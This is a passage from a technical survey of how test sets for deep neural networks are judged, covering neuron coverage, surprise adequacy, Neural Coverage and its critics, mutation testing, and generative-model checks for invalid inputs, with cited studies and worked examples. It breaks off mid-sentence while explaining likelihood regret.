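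Neuron coverage may fall short partly because it assumes that each neuron responds to one feature. Harel-Canada and colleagues point to published visualisations in which a single neuron responds to cats, foxes and cars. Even if each neuron did respond to one feature, full coverage would require few images, since a single picture of a car at a stop sign covers both a neuron that detects vehicles and one that detects stop signs.

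### Coverage and robustness

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examines robustness, which is how well a network resists small, deliberate changes to its inputs. The researchers trained 25 networks, 14 on MNIST digits and 11 on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network in three ways and retrained it separately on the original data plus each resulting set of adversarial examples. The experiment covered 100 networks in total and took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

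One study compared eight coverage scores with two measures of robustness. The CLEVER score estimates how large a change to an image must be before it could cause an error, and the Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change when the input changes by a given amount. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation was a weak one between strong neuron activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

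In their first comparison, Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through every network trained on the same data, so differences in coverage came from the networks and not from the tests. Similarly, if one set of tests runs 90% of the lines in one program and 60% in another, that doesn't show that the first program has fewer bugs. Their second comparison is more relevant to testers. They checked whether adversarial examples that added more coverage also led to a bigger gain in robustness after retraining, and found no positive correlation for any coverage criterion. For top-k neuron coverage on CIFAR-10, the correlation was negative.

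Dong and colleagues tentatively suggest that the criteria are too weak to distinguish robust networks from fragile ones. They add that retraining is not like fixing a bug, because a retrained network may differ from the original in many other ways. The results also depended on the type of network, and the GoogLeNet family, which has wide layers, often showed correlations opposite to those of the other networks.

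Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, came closer to isolating the effect of coverage. They repeated and extended the experiments in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), with nine networks and four collections of images, including satellite photographs. They generated tests with DeepHunter, a coverage-driven tool that makes nine kinds of random change to an image. Four of these alter the pixel values directly, such as by adjusting the brightness or adding noise, and the other five include rotation and blurring.

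In one experiment, Yang and colleagues kept only images that the network got wrong, divided them into those that raised coverage and those that did not, and retrained the network on each group. If coverage adds something beyond the errors themselves, the first group should produce better networks. They found no significant difference on 11 measures of quality, including the error rate on adversarial examples. The p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, against a significance threshold of 0.05. Two of the measures came fairly close to that threshold, and the result doesn't prove that the groups were equally useful, but the experiment gave no good reason to prefer images that raise coverage.

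Yang and colleagues also compared DeepHunter with PGD and a similar attack that takes less computation. Both attacks ignore coverage, and they caused errors on a significantly larger share of images than DeepHunter did (p < 0.001). However, retraining a network on the attacks' images did not repair the errors DeepHunter had found, and on average made the network slightly worse on DeepHunter's images. This held even when the researchers restricted DeepHunter to changing pixel values directly, the only kind of change the attacks make. They concluded that the two approaches uncover different defects.

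Defenders of coverage can cite this result, but it is unclear whether coverage caused the difference. The kind of change may have caused it instead, since DeepHunter makes random changes such as brightening a whole picture, while an attack adds a finely calculated pattern. Testing this would require applying DeepHunter's random changes without the coverage goal, and none of the five methods that Yang and colleagues compared did that.

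### Counting faults instead of errors

All of these experiments used artificially altered images, and most judged tests by the number of errors, even though many errors can share one cause. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) instead used unaltered images and grouped the errors into probable faults.

The researchers first collected the images that a network got wrong, from both the training data and the test set. A separate classifier, VGG-16, turned each image into 512 numbers that describe its content. The researchers added two more numbers, for the correct label and the network's label. They then compressed these lists into fewer dimensions, used an algorithm to find dense clusters, and discarded the images that belonged to none. They counted each cluster as one fault. For one network that classifies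 digits, 1,215 errors on the test set and 8,055 on the training data produced 85 clusters.

A cluster represents a fault only if its errors share a cause, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this by retraining. They added 85% of the images in a cluster to the original training data, retrained the network, and tested it on the other 15%. They did this for the ten largest clusters in each of two networks. The original networks had got all these images wrong. After retraining, the first network got 66.6% of the held-out images right, but only 27.7% of the images in other clusters. For the second, the figures were 69% and 29.8%. The errors within a cluster therefore seem to be related, although retraining on one cluster also corrected more than a quarter of the errors in the others.

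For each of six combinations of network and image collection, the researchers then drew 60 random samples of images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000. They counted the faults each sample revealed and calculated its score on seven coverage criteria. They could therefore check whether each criterion had a positive and statistically significant correlation with faults in 30 cases, one for each combination and sample size.

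| Criterion | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| K-multisection neuron coverage | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

Surprise coverage compares a test's activations with those of the training data. In total, 18 of the 210 correlations between coverage and faults were significant and positive. About 5 would be expected by chance if coverage and faults were unrelated, so there may be a weak relationship. It is too unreliable for a tester to use, and neuron coverage did hardly better than chance. Geometric diversity, which measures how much the images in a set differ from one another without using the tested network, had a significant positive correlation with faults in all 30 cases.

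This experiment also has limitations. With 60 samples, a correlation had to reach about 0.25 to count as significant, so the method would have missed weaker relationships. The networks were also poor for their type. The two digit readers classified 87.9% and 84.5% of the test images correctly, whereas networks of the same two designs scored about 99% in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Better networks make fewer and perhaps different errors, and the experiment can't rule out that coverage relates to those errors differently.

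### What defenders of coverage can reply

Harel-Canada and colleagues criticise neuron coverage (NC), but they write that they "do not claim that NC is useless" and that they measured a lack of correlation, not causation. They warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests. A coverage criterion could still show that a test set has left much of the network's behaviour unexercised.

For that to work, coverage should at least rise when a test set becomes more varied. It seldom did in the experiments of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who compared the seven coverage scores with geometric diversity in 175 configurations and found only 13 positive, significant correlations. Coverage tracked variety better in the language-model experiments of Ren and colleagues, so the reply has some support for text but little for images. Yan (2020) gives it some further support, reporting that criteria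 based on a network's structure and other criteria complement each other. On that view, a tester would use neuron coverage alongside other measures.

Another reply is that testers use code coverage even though it has the same problem. In 2014 Inozemtseva and Holmes found that code coverage is not strongly correlated with how effective a set of tests is, and Harel-Canada and colleagues cite this as a parallel to their own result. But code coverage has a justification that doesn't depend on this correlation, because a fault in a line of code can't have shown up in any result if no test has run that line.

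A similar argument applies to a neuron whose activation is zero in every test, because its outgoing weights have not affected any answer. But the argument works only at a threshold of 0, and at that threshold 100 unaltered images already covered more than 95% of the neurons in Harel-Canada and colleagues' two photograph classifiers. At a threshold of 0.5, the same images covered about 5% of one network and 1% of the other, but the uncovered neurons may still have influenced every answer. A low score at a high threshold therefore doesn't mean that the tests left parts of the network unused in the way that tests can leave lines of code unexecuted.

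The stronger reply is that adversarial success is a poor stand-in for faults. It applies to Harel-Canada and colleagues, who equate the two, and to the robustness studies, which measure resistance to attack rather than the operational failure rate. A network can be easy to fool on purpose and still make very few errors in ordinary use. Aghababaeyan and colleagues make the same objection and add that earlier researchers found a positive correlation between coverage and errors when test sets contained adversarial examples, but no significant correlation in natural test sets.

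This reply weakens some of the evidence against coverage, but it weakens the evidence for coverage more, because the early successes also depended on adversarial examples. It does not affect the results for natural images. Those results are uncertain for other reasons, since the clusters only approximate faults and VGG-16 may group images differently from the tested network.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

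More recent work has not settled the question in favour of coverage. In 2025 Guo and colleagues still listed the correlation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge. Kim and colleagues question the experiments behind the Neural Coverage criterion. Such experiments check whether the criterion ranks several test sets in their true order of quality, so that order must be known. Kim and colleagues found weaknesses in how the original experiments established it, which makes the criterion's good results less convincing.

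The evidence on language models is also discouraging. Ren and colleagues altered two groups of texts, only one of which made a model err, and found almost no extra coverage from that group. Altering both groups makes their comparison fairer than the one in DeepGauge. The criteria may behave differently in the much larger models that people use now.

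## Does comparing activations with those of the training data give a better measure?

DeepGauge counts a test that takes a neuron slightly outside its training range the same as one that takes it far outside. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed measuring how much a test's activations differ from those of the training inputs, which they called *surprise*. They expected networks to make more errors on unfamiliar inputs, and wanted test sets to range from inputs similar to the training data to inputs very different from it.

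### Scoring a single input

The tester first runs the training data through the trained network and records the activations of a chosen group of neurons, usually one layer. The list of activations for one input is its *activation trace*. In a layer of 100 neurons, a trace has 100 numbers, so it is a point in 100-dimensional space. The tester then records the trace of a new input and compares it with the training traces in one of two ways.

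*Likelihood-based surprise* uses kernel density estimation. This method places a small bell curve on every training trace and averages the heights of all the curves at the position of the new trace. The surprise is the negative logarithm of that average:

$$\text{LSA}(x) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x_i} K(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i))\right)$$

Here α(x) is the trace of the new input, the x_i are the training inputs, |A| is the number of training traces, and K is the bell curve. Suppose one neuron had activations of 1, 2 and 3 in training, and the bell curves have a standard deviation of 1. A new input with an activation of 2 has a density of 0.294 and a surprise of 1.2. One with an activation of 6 has a density of 0.0015 and a surprise of 6.5.

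*Distance-based surprise* works only for classifiers. The tester finds the nearest training trace in the class that the network chose for the new input, x_a, and then the trace nearest to x_a in any other class, x_b. The surprise is the ratio of the two distances:

$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a)\|}{\|\alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b)\|}$$

For example, a network with two neurons in the chosen layer labels a new image as a cat, and the image's trace is (2, 3). The nearest training cat is at (2, 1), a distance of 2. The training image of another class nearest to that cat is a dog at (6, 1), a distance of 4. The surprise is the first distance divided by the second, 2/4 = 0.5. If the new image's trace were (2, 7), its surprise would be 6/4 = 1.5.

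For classifiers, Kim, Feldt and Yoo also calculate the likelihood version within the class the network chose, because an image can be unusual for a cat without being unusual overall. Neither version needs a person to label the new input.

### From scores to surprise coverage

A score describes only one input, so the tester calculates *surprise coverage* to describe a test set. The tester chooses an upper limit U, divides the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets, and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one test's score.

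Suppose four tests have scores of 0.4, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.6. With a limit of 2 and four buckets, each bucket is 0.5 wide. The first two tests fall in the bottom bucket, the third falls in another, and the fourth is above the limit, so the tests cover two of the four buckets, or 50%. With a limit of 1, the same tests cover 25%, and with a limit of 4 they cover 75%.

Surprise coverage counts discrete items, so it has the properties a coverage criterion needs. But its percentages depend heavily on the limit, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo chose by hand. For the likelihood version, they set it to 2,000 for a digit-recognition network and 5 for one of two steering networks. They also used 1,000 buckets, and each test reaches at most one, so full coverage requires at least 1,000 tests.

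### Why surprise is not rarity in operation

The likelihood version uses the density of activations in one layer for training inputs of one class, which doesn't show how probable an input is in operation. If a collection of road signs includes as many pictures of a rare sign as of a common one, a clear picture of the rare sign gets a low surprise, even if a car meets that sign only once a year. The distance version uses no frequencies, because only the nearest traces matter. Surprise coverage, like the neuron criteria, also ignores how many tests reach each item.

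A very high surprise score may mean that the input doesn't belong in the test set, so Kim, Feldt and Yoo set an upper limit on the score. They give the example of a traffic sign shown to a network that classifies animal photographs. They also found that road images altered by DeepTest tended to be harder for a person to recognise when their surprise was higher.

A low surprise score doesn't mean that an input is likely, either. Adversarial examples from the CW attack would hardly ever occur naturally, yet in the last hidden layer of the digit network they had lower likelihood-based surprise than the ordinary test images.

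### How well surprise works

On two simple tasks, MNIST and CIFAR-10, Kim, Feldt and Yoo found that accuracy was lower on the more surprising test images. They also used the surprise scores to separate adversarial examples from ordinary images. They measured this by the AUC, roughly the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across five attacks, the distance-based version of surprise, calculated from all neurons, had an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on MNIST and 0.72 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10.

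The choice of layer can greatly change these results. On CIFAR-10, the likelihood version detected images from one attack with an AUC of 0.63 in the first layer and almost 1.00 in a late one. For a different attack, an early layer gave 0.93 and the last hidden layer 0.59. A tester who doesn't know which unusual inputs to expect can't pick the best layer in advance.

Surprise was also useful for choosing images for retraining. Kim, Feldt and Yoo retrained networks on 100 adversarial or synthetic images at a time, drawn from narrower or wider ranges of surprise. The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons. In the largest gain they highlight, the digit network's accuracy on one attack rose from 15.6% to only 28.7%.

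Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained the same digit network 100 times and repeated the detection test on each copy. The distance version had an average AUC of 0.97 for adversarial images but 0.84 for realistic corruptions such as changed contrast. The likelihood version averaged 0.92 and 0.78. Both versions were therefore worse at detecting the kind of change that a camera might meet. The likelihood version also varied more between copies, from 0.88 to 0.96 on adversarial images, although the copies differed only in the random elements of training.

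Both versions take a lot of computation because they compare every test with many training traces. Weiss and colleagues cut the calculation time by up to 97% with better code, and found that using a random third of the training data hardly reduced the distance version's ability to detect unusual images. Even so, a team at Axis Communications, a maker of network cameras, chose another measure, partly because the surprise calculations did not scale to its data, according to *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022).

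None of this shows that surprise coverage finds faults. In experiments on natural images by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, surprise coverage seldom correlated with faults.

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) had more success in *TEASMA* by fitting a separate prediction formula for each network. They measured the surprise coverage of subsets of the training data and the share of faults each subset detected, then used the relationship between the two to predict how many faults other test sets would detect. Across seven image networks, predictions from the distance version correlated strongly with the actual shares, with a typical error of 17 percentage points. The likelihood version did not work. The shape of the relationship varied so much between networks that the raw coverage score could not be used alone to estimate fault detection.

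This result may not contradict the one from Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who compared samples of equal size. Larger test sets reach more buckets and find more faults, so coverage could predict faults partly because both increase with size.

### Neural Coverage

Surprise compares whole traces, but it reduces each one to a single distance or density before it measures coverage. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) proposed *Neural Coverage* (NLC), a criterion that measures the spread of the activations directly. They presented it at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023. They argue that a neuron is a poor unit because neurons in a layer work together, and one below its threshold can still affect the answer, so they treat the whole layer as the unit.

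They began with eight requirements for a criterion:

1. It should describe activations as continuous numbers, without thresholds or sections.
2. It should take account of correlations between neurons.
3. It should analyse how a layer's activations are distributed.
4. It should respond to density, meaning where activations are common and where they are rare.
5. It should be able to use knowledge from the training data.
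6. It should consist of matrix operations, which graphics processors handle quickly.
7. Updating it for a new test should be cheap.
8. It should have no settings for the tester to choose.

They rated twelve earlier criteria, including neuron coverage and surprise coverage, and found that none met all eight requirements. They designed NLC to meet all eight, so it is unsurprising that by their assessment it does. A criterion could meet all eight and still give a score that falls when tests are added, depends on the order of the tests, or has no maximum.

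NLC uses the variance of each neuron, which is its average squared distance from its mean, and the covariance of each pair, which is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. These numbers form a table called the covariance matrix, with the variances on the diagonal. For a layer l with m neurons, the score is the sum of the absolute values of all entries, divided by the number of entries, and the network's score is the sum over its layers:

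$$\text{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i,j} |\text{cov}(n_i, n_j)|$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two tests produce activations of (2, 1) and (−2, −1). The variances are 4 and 1, and the covariance, which appears twice in the matrix, is 2, so the score is (4 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.25. Adding two tests with activations of (2, −1) and (−2, 1) leaves the variances the same but reduces the covariance to zero and the score to 1.25. The larger set includes all four combinations of high and low activations, while the smaller one includes only two.

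### What Yuan and colleagues found

A criterion has no correct value to check against, so Yuan and colleagues built test sets whose order they considered obvious. From 100 test images they made 10,000 slightly noisy copies, and then a set of 100,000. They assumed that the original 10,000 test images were the most varied, followed by the 100,000 copies and then the 10,000 copies. For a ResNet50 network on CIFAR-10, the scores rose above the level that the training data had already reached by these amounts:

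| Test set | Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | Distance-based surprise coverage (buckets of 0.1) | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 test images | 2.15 points | 146 buckets | 1.03 |
| 100,000 noisy copies | 4.54 points | 426 buckets | 0.47 |
| 10,000 noisy copies | 2.52 points | 307 buckets | 0.05 |

Only NLC put the three sets in the expected order. It also did so on five other image classifiers and a network that judges film reviews, and it ranked input sets for two image generators as expected. The newest of these network designs date from 2018. Most of the earlier criteria gave their highest scores to the largest set.

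The second comparison used adversarial examples, which Yuan and colleagues assumed should score higher than ordinary test images because they cause more errors. On CIFAR-10, NLC, the boundary criteria from DeepGauge and distance-based surprise coverage all scored them higher. The researchers then altered 1,000 test images in similar ways, keeping only changes that did not affect the network's answers. On ResNet50, the images altered with the PGD attack reached 463 surprise buckets, more than three times as many as the 10,000 ordinary images, but raised NLC by only 0.20. This is further evidence that surprise coverage measures unfamiliarity.

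Finally, Yuan and colleagues used each criterion to guide a program that repeatedly alters images. On CIFAR-10, 8,716 of the 10,000 images produced with NLC caused errors, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 produced with random changes. The NLC images also scored slightly better for naturalness. However, the guided program could try up to 50 changes before keeping one, whereas the random program kept the first. A baseline that also chose among up to 50 changes, but by a simpler rule, would give a better estimate of how much of the gain came from NLC.

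### The critique of 2026

Kim and colleagues accept the design of the last experiment but dispute most of the rest. They have a stake in the outcome because Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo created surprise adequacy, but most of their objections are mathematical and anyone can check them.

The first is that adding tests can lower the score, as in the two-neuron example, and that ignoring such tests, as Yuan and colleagues do, makes the score depend on the order of the tests. To measure the effect of order, Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three networks on two collections. The gap between the highest and lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% of the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. The scores of Yuan and colleagues' test sets mostly differed by much more than this, so order probably doesn't explain their ranking. But it could reverse the ranking of two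 good test sets with similar scores.

The second objection is that NLC has no maximum. Yuan and colleagues chose not to set one, arguing that nobody can eliminate a network's errors and that coverage of a network differs from coverage of code. They advise developers to raise the score as far as they can, so developers have no target score at which to stop.

Their third objection is that adding up the entries discards the pattern in the matrix. They compare two layers of three neurons:

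$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 4 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

In the first layer, the middle neuron varies with each of its neighbours. In the second, the outer two vary together and the middle one is unrelated to either. The entries of each layer's covariance matrix add up to 16, so NLC gives both layers the same score. It also counts every covariance twice and every variance once.

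Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the matrix, which measures the volume that the activations spread over. It is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. The determinant also fixes the problem in the two-neuron example above. The two tests lie on a line, which has no area, so their determinant is 0. Adding the other two tests raises it to 4.

They admit that the determinant doesn't fix the main defects. For a single neuron it is the variance, so adding tests can still lower it, and it still has no maximum. It also takes longer to calculate, and it is zero whenever one neuron never varies or a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests. They think a continuous measure of volume might avoid the first defect, but would be hard to calculate and to express as a percentage.

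The fourth objection concerns the sum over layers. Activations vary far more in some layers than in others, and the last layer supplied over 89% of the total score in every network that Kim and colleagues tested. NLC therefore mostly measures the last layer. Yuan and colleagues had intended to include all layers, though one could argue that the last contains the most meaningful features. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, but one test set may then score higher on some layers and lower on others, with no way to tell which is better overall.

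They also question the assumed order of the test sets. They selected 100 varied CIFAR-10 images, made noisy copies, and compared the average pattern of activations with that of the full test set. The difference was over 100 times smaller than for copies of 100 images that were all alike, and copies of 100 random images matched the full set just as closely. Measured by activations, a set of copies can therefore retain most of the original's variety. But this measure compares averages, so a set can match the average activations of 10,000 images and still contain only 100 different scenes. The assumption that the original set is more varied therefore remains reasonable for many purposes.

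### Seeded faults

Kim and colleagues' other counterexample relies on *mutation testing*. In ordinary software, a tester makes many copies of a program, puts one small fault into each, and measures the share of these *mutants* that the tests expose, called the mutation score. For a neural network, the tester can alter the trained weights, or corrupt the training data or training program and then retrain. *DeepMutation* (2018) introduced both methods and demonstrated them on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

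Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime, a tool by three of the critique's authors that inserts faults before training. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), its 24 types of fault come from 793 real ones and include wrong labels and a badly chosen learning rate. Because training involves chance, DeepCrime trains the original and each faulty version many times and compares the two groups of trained models statistically.

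Yuan and colleagues had assumed that images with harmless adversarial changes were a weaker test set than ordinary images. In Kim and colleagues' test on 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network, the altered images exposed 46 mutants and the ordinary ones 44. Kim and colleagues explain that even harmless changes move an image closer to the point where the network's answer would change. The result shows that the assumed order is not always right, but a gap of two mutants is too small to show that altered images are better in general. Set size also matters. Yuan and colleagues' altered set was a tenth the size of the ordinary one, and Kim and colleagues don't state the size of theirs.

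They propose a safer way to judge a criterion, in which the tester starts with a small test set and keeps adding tests. Each set contains all the previous ones, so later sets can't be worse at exposing faults, and nobody has to guess which set is more varied. The tester can then check how strongly the criterion responds to each addition.

Seeded faults are useful evidence only if they resemble real ones. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) compared mutants seeded before training and mutants seeded after training with reproducible faults from four public collections. For each test input, they estimated how often it exposed the real fault and how often it exposed a mutant. Inputs that exposed pre-training mutants were significantly more likely to expose the real fault than inputs that exposed post-training mutants. This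 supports the choice of DeepCrime, although its mutants contain one fault at a time and real networks often have several.

In a trial by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues on one small digit-recognition network, the more realistic analysis with DeepCrime took over 123 hours, while a tool that alters finished networks took less than 49 minutes. They used the faster kind of tool to predict how well test sets detect faults, and it was still more accurate than surprise coverage, with a typical error of 9 percentage points.

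Mutation scores also depend on how testers define them. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give an example with two mutants of a digit reader and four test images: two 3s, a 5 and a 7. One mutant misreads one of the 3s and the 5, and the other misreads all four images. If a single misread image is enough to expose a mutant, the score is 100%. DeepMutation's formula instead counts how many of the ten digits each mutant misreads, so the two 3s count once. The total is 2 + 3 = 5 out of a possible 20, or 25%.

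### A simpler distance from 2025

Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, looked for a substitute for mutation scores that takes less time to compute. Their measure, LSCD, uses the average training trace of each class as the centre of that class. It then averages the tests' distances from the centres of their correct classes, first within each class and then across classes. Unlike surprise, it needs labels. Calculating it for 129 mutants took under 3 minutes, compared with about 100 minutes for a fast version of distance-based surprise coverage.

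LSCD had a correlation of 0.87 with the mutation score, compared with 0.25 for distance-based surprise coverage. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Vekariya and colleagues calculated the correlations over mutants, and badly damaged mutants both change more answers and scatter their activations more widely. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect differences between the networks, as in the first comparison by Dong and colleagues, and be little help in judging which tests are better. Plain accuracy had an even stronger correlation with the mutation score, at −0.95.

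LSCD is also an average, so adding an ordinary image near its class centre lowers the score, just as adding small activations can lower NLC. The digit test set scored 25.3, and a set of altered digits on which the network was only 3.9% accurate scored 57.2, so a tester who maximised LSCD alone would discard the ordinary digits.

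## Can a generative model tell which test inputs could occur in operation?

Neither neuron coverage nor surprise coverage reliably keeps invalid inputs out of a test set. A generative model can check for them more directly, because it learns from the training data what the network's inputs normally look like. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) used one to inspect the tests generated by three tools. They were worried that invalid inputs would raise coverage scores and waste developers' time, since developers have to investigate every failure a tool reports. The check assumes that the training data resemble the inputs met in operation, which is often untrue.

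### Scoring an image by how well a VAE rebuilds it

Their validator is a VAE of a design that An and Cho published in 2015. An ordinary decoder outputs one brightness for each pixel. This one outputs a mean and a standard deviation, which describe a bell curve of plausible brightnesses. To score an image, the algorithm encodes it, draws a code at random from the small range that the encoder gives, and decodes that code. The *reconstruction probability* is the density that the resulting bell curves N give to the image's real pixels:

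$$\text{RP}(x) = \prod_{i} N(x_i;\ \mu_i, \sigma_i)$$

Here x_i is the brightness of pixel i, and μ_i and σ_i are the decoder's mean and standard deviation for it. Take an image with only two pixels, for which the decoder gives means of 0.8 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.1. If the real pixels are 0.9 and 0.1, the densities are 2.42 and 3.99, and the score is 9.7. If the second pixel is 0.5 instead, its density falls to 0.0013 and the score to 0.003. (Despite the name, these are densities, so they can exceed 1.)

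The score measures how well the VAE can rebuild an image from its code, but not how common that code is, so a rare kind of image that the VAE rebuilds well can score as high as a common kind. The score may therefore help to sort valid inputs from invalid ones, but it doesn't measure how often a valid input will occur.

Sorting requires a threshold, which Dola and colleagues set using a second dataset that represents invalid inputs. Its images must have the same dimensions as the valid ones but show different things. For MNIST digits, they used FashionMNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. For SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs, they used CIFAR-10.

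They scored both datasets, tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted images that are valid) and recall (the share of valid images that are accepted). A threshold that accepts 90 of 100 valid images and 30 of 100 invalid ones has a precision of 75%, a recall of 90% and an F-measure of 0.82. The best thresholds reached F-measures of 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN. These figures only measure how well the VAE separates digits from clothing, or house numbers from animals and vehicles. Digits that a test generator has slightly damaged are harder to judge.

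### Sorting the output of three test generators

The researchers applied the validator to tests for eight classifiers, four for each dataset. DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic generated the tests. DLFuzz adds slight noise to an image until the network makes a mistake, and DeepConcolic calculates inputs that satisfy a coverage criterion. On average, the validator classified 42% of the generated inputs as invalid, including every input from DeepConcolic.

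The share of invalid images varied widely around the average. For the digit networks, more than 90% of DeepXplore's images were invalid when it covered part of the picture with a small patch, but fewer than 1% were invalid when it used its "blackout" change. For DLFuzz, 36% to 46% of images were invalid on three digit networks and below 1% on the fourth. A tool's share of invalid images therefore depends on its settings and on the network it is testing.

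Dola and colleagues then compared the coverage of the valid and invalid inputs, using neuron coverage and three DeepGauge criteria. The invalid inputs reached at least as much coverage as the valid ones in 72% of the 96 comparisons. That figure is inflated, because a third of the comparisons involved DeepConcolic, which had no valid inputs to compare. In the other 64, the published figures put the share at about 60%, including some ties at zero coverage. The two groups also differed in size, and larger groups tend to cover more.

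One of their examples avoids the problem of size. In a digit network with 52 neurons, 100 valid inputs from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons and 100 invalid ones activated 35. Together they activated 42, so six neurons responded only to the invalid inputs. A tester who kept all 200 would report 81% coverage, although the valid inputs alone reached 69%.

### Searching for errors among valid inputs

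A tester could simply run the validator afterwards and throw the invalid inputs away, but the tool would still have spent its time making them. Dola and colleagues put the validator into the search itself. To DeepXplore's objective, which already rewards disagreement between networks and neuron coverage, they added the reconstruction probability:

$$\text{objective}(x) = \text{DeepXplore's objective}(x) + \lambda \times \text{RP}(x)$$

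The researchers chose λ, the weight of the new term, by trying a range of values. At each step, the algorithm makes the small change to the pixels that raises the whole sum most. If the new image causes an error and its reconstruction probability is above the threshold, the algorithm saves it and moves to the next starting image. It gives up on a starting image after 30 steps.

The comparison used 200 starting images from each dataset and added a filter to DeepXplore so that both methods kept only valid inputs. The combined search produced 5.6 times as many valid inputs on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, although the MNIST counts in the paper's run-time figures (191 against 36) give a ratio of 5.3. The gain was largest on three small digit networks, where DeepXplore alone found 7 valid inputs and the combined search found 139. Neuron coverage was at least as high as with DeepXplore alone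 on all eight networks, and the average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

The same VAE guided the search and classified the results, so these figures don't show that people would accept the extra inputs. The researchers repeated the earlier sorting with another generative model, PixelCNN++, which estimates an image's density pixel by pixel. Both models rejected everything from DeepConcolic as invalid, but PixelCNN++ also rejected every DLFuzz image for the digit networks. For one of those networks, the VAE had rejected fewer than 1% of the DLFuzz images, so at least one of the models must have misclassified many of them.

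### When a model prefers foreign images

Dola and colleagues chose MNIST and SVHN partly to avoid a known problem with generative models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) had trained models on one dataset and measured the density they gave to images from another. They used Glow, which turns images into simple random numbers by reversible steps, so its density can be computed exactly. Density is usually reported in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher density, and so a supposedly more probable image.

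| Glow trained on | Its own test images | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN house numbers) |

In both cases the model gave higher density to a kind of image it had never seen. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits, which makes the SVHN house numbers denser on average by a factor of around 2^3,300. The whole distribution of densities had shifted, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. The same thing happened with VAEs and with PixelCNN, the predecessor of PixelCNN++. A model trained on SVHN did not give higher density to CIFAR-10, which is why SVHN was a safe choice for testing the validator. A team whose network classifies animals and vehicles has to train the validator on images like those in CIFAR-10, where the problem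 does occur.

Part of the explanation seems to be that simple images get high densities. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) later reported that a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.57 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test images but only 0.85 for images of one uniform colour. The model can predict the rest of a plain image from part of it.

The densest inputs hardly ever occur, and the same is true of the most likely sequence of coin tosses. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence turns up only about once in 38,000 attempts, because nearly all the probability belongs to the vast number of sequences with roughly ten tails, called the *typical set*. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed checking whether an input's density is close to the average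 for the model's own data, and rejecting inputs whose density is too high or too low. This worked in many of the difficult cases, but results on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of model. Xiao and colleagues also object that the test works only on batches of inputs, while a tester usually wants a result for each image.

### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues designed a repair for VAEs called *likelihood regret*. A VAE can't calculate an image's likelihood exactly, but its two training goals, rebuilding images accurately and giving them ordinary codes, combine into a lower bound on it, L.

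The encoder has learned to choose codes that work well across the whole training set, and for a familiar image its choice should already be close to the best possible. For a foreign image there is more room for improvement. The method calculates the bound with the trained encoder, then holds the decoder fixed and adjusts the code distribution, or the encoder that produces it, for this one image until the bound stops rising. The regret is the gain:

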